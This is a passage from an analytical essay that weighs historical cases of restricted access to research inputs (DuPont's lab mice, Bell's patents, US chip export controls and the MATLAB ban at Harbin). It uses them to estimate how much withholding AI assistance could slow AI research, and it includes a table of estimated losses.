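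Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers, each the first to describe a particular lab mouse. About a tenth described mice covered by the agreements. The rest, which served as the comparison group, described mice made in other ways or carrying natural mutations. Citations to the papers on the newly available mice rose significantly. According to Williams, the increase was 20% to 40% in an earlier version of the study.

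Most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before. The papers citing the mice also appeared in a wider range of journals and used many keywords not previously linked to those mice. Easier access therefore brought in new people with new questions, as well as more work on existing ones. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also found that scientists did not create fewer new mice, even though weaker rights could have removed the reward for making them.

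The effect of easing DuPont's restrictions depended on what the company had restricted. Researchers had found it hard to get Cre-lox mice at all, and basic research increased when the mice became available. Researchers could already get Onco mice but needed separate licenses as their work moved toward applications. For these mice, the increase was in applied research.

This is the best historical evidence that denying scientists tools, knowledge or equipment can narrow their research. A laboratory that loses AI help may finish its main projects nearly on time by dropping its speculative ones. If some of those would have led to better training methods, the loss would slow progress later, and comparing how long the main projects take would not reveal the slowdown.

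The comparison is limited because a university scientist is usually free to choose a new question, while staff at an AI company work toward a product and share a fixed supply of chips. With AI help, the company's staff may just run more versions of the same experiment.

### Bell's patents

In 1949, the US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor two years earlier. The 1956 settlement required the company to license all its existing patents without charge, except to three large companies that already had agreements to exchange patents with it. The order covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force.

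Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched 4,533 of these Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields, with equal numbers of citations before the lawsuit. Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited the Bell patents 17% more than the matched ones, a difference of about 1,000 citations. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports that the gap closed around 1960 and 1961, roughly when the Bell patents expired, and puts the value of the extra inventions at up to $5.8 billion.

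Before the settlement, Bell charged licensees between 1% and 6% of a product's net sales price, and less if they offered patents in return. These fees were modest, and small companies gained most from their removal. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose 32%, while those from large, old companies rose only about 6%. Large companies find it easier to negotiate licences, just as the leading AI laboratories can use their own models when a competitor withholds its own.

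Free access to the patents had no measurable effect in telecommunications, the industry targeted by the lawsuit. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, so a competitor with free access to the technology still had no one to sell to. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirmed in the published version that the lasting increase in innovation came only in other markets. AI help would similarly do little for a laboratory held back by a shortage of chips.

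After the settlement, Bell built on its patents less, but gains elsewhere more than offset this. Sharing Bell's technology therefore increased innovation overall, which suggests that withholding it had slowed the whole field. But a patent covers a finished idea, and the settlement left Bell free to keep its newest research ahead of everyone else's.

### Advanced chips

US controls on chip exports to China are the closest of these cases to AI, but their effect is the hardest to measure. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The chip designer Nvidia responded with versions for China, such as the H800, which had slower connections between chips. The government restricted those too a year later, and has changed the rules several times since.

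Chinese developers adapted partly through engineering. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. Its engineers wrote their own low-level communication code to make better use of the chips' slower connections. Chinese companies have also turned to domestic AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line.

The controls left no similar group of Chinese developers unaffected, so nobody can calculate the loss as economists did for genes or patents. A rough comparison can start from Parrack's estimate that the United States had about nine times as much AI compute as China. If a Chinese developer had a ninth of its American rival's training compute, and both supplies grew 3.3-fold a year, it could match any given American training run only about 22 months later (ln 9 / ln 3.3 = 1.84 years). Yet the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier.

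The lag in capabilities may be smaller than the gap in chips because Chinese developers found more efficient methods, learned from published research, distilled American models, or concentrated their chips on fewer projects. National totals also include chips that serve customers, and American companies divide their supply among several competing laboratories. Some of the ninefold gap would probably exist without export controls, so the calculation can't isolate their effect. It does show that a large shortage of one input need not produce an equally large lag in capabilities.

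Export controls reduce a developer's compute, and withholding AI assistance reduces its research labor. Each can worsen the effect of the other, because AI help with writing kernels is most useful on unfamiliar chips, which export controls can push a developer to use. Denying a developer both could therefore set it back more than the sum of the two separate losses. A developer that can use a strong model to write its kernels can recover some of what it lost to export controls.

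### MATLAB at Harbin

Losing access to research software is another close comparison, but the evidence is much weaker. In 2020, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University lost access to MATLAB, an American program that engineers use for calculation and simulation, after the US government put both universities on its trade blacklist. Lew and Xue's *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* reports that students said they had other options, including open-source technology.

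CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020) reported a prediction by Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese telecom industry association, that the ban would be inconvenient at first but would not harm academic research in the long term. Xiang also expected it to push China to develop similar tools. CGTN is a state broadcaster, and Xiang made these predictions within days of the ban. No published study has measured whether research at the two universities slowed.

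Enforcement was also a problem. In *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls*, Lew (2020) found from tender documents that Beihang University had obtained MATLAB through third parties in China, despite having been under US sanctions for almost 20 years. Resellers could also help users get around limits on an AI model. But an AI company can see the requests that reach its servers and may be able to close a suspicious account, which is harder to do with a program installed on a university's computers.

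### What decided how much people lost

Some of the studies measured a gain after a restriction ended, so the table converts those gains into losses relative to the unrestricted level to make the results comparable. For example, follow-on work rose 17% when Bell's patents became free, which means the fees had held it about 15% below its free level (1 − 1/1.17).

| Input denied | What the researchers counted | Loss under the restriction |
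|---|---|---|
| Recent German research | Papers by US biochemists | 33% |
| Celera's genes | Later research and diagnostic tests | 20% to 30% |
| DuPont's mice | Citations to the papers describing them | 17% to 29% |
| Bell's patents, start-ups and individuals | Citations in later patents | 24% |
| Bell's patents, large old companies | Citations in later patents | 6% |

The first row counts everything that the affected scientists published in leading journals, while the other rows count only work that used the restricted item. A geneticist who avoided a Celera gene could study a different gene, so research as a whole fell by less than 20% to 30%. For the same reason, if AI developers use a restricted kind of help 25% less, their overall progress doesn't necessarily fall by 25%.

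The availability of substitutes explains much of the variation between these cases. Large companies had their own technology to trade with Bell, and engineers in Harbin had open-source programs, but a biochemist in 1917 had no other source for discoveries made that year in Berlin. Findings from other patent studies vary just as widely. Watzinger and colleagues cite one that found gene patents had no effect on later research, and another that found follow-on work rose 50% after courts struck patents down. The second study looked at patents that someone thought worth challenging in court, so they were probably unusually hard to work around.

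The time needed to build a substitute matters as much as its quality. The public project replaced Celera's data within about two years, on a publicly known schedule. Advanced chips take much longer to replace because a country needs factories and specialized machines as well as designs. A competing AI model can arrive within months, as frequent changes at the top of the benchmark rankings show. Withholding a model should therefore do the most damage just after a large jump in capability, before competitors have had time to build a substitute.

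There is less evidence that denial helps by forcing people to build their own replacements. During the war and the boycott, the subjects of papers from the two camps grew less alike, which suggests that scientists on each side pursued their own lines of research. But those who had depended on the other side still published less, even years later. Access can also take a long time to produce results. Iaria and colleagues cite a study that found American inventors patented more in the 1930s because the US government had licensed German patents to them after the war. China's chip industry may turn out to be a better example of denial spurring effort, but that effort has also used money and engineers' time that could have gone to other work.

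### How AI assistance differs

A withheld gene sequence or patent stays the same, but a withheld AI model and whatever researchers use instead both improve every few months. The closest precedent in this respect is the delay in getting foreign science after 1914, because German researchers kept making discoveries while Americans waited for German journals.

AI assistance also comes from several competing suppliers. DuPont and Bell each controlled technology that researchers could not legally get elsewhere, but a programmer refused by one AI company can immediately ask another. The historical losses are therefore a poor estimate of how much one company could slow research by acting alone. They are more relevant to a rule that all suppliers follow.

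The largest difference is that AI does some of the work itself. The biochemists who lost German journals kept their assistants and their own working hours. A laboratory that lost all its AI models would lose information, tools and a large part of its workforce at once. Iaria and colleagues cite earlier research by Waldinger that found scientific output depends more on people than on physical equipment. To the extent that AI agents now do the work of research staff, losing them completely could harm a laboratory more than any of the losses in the table.
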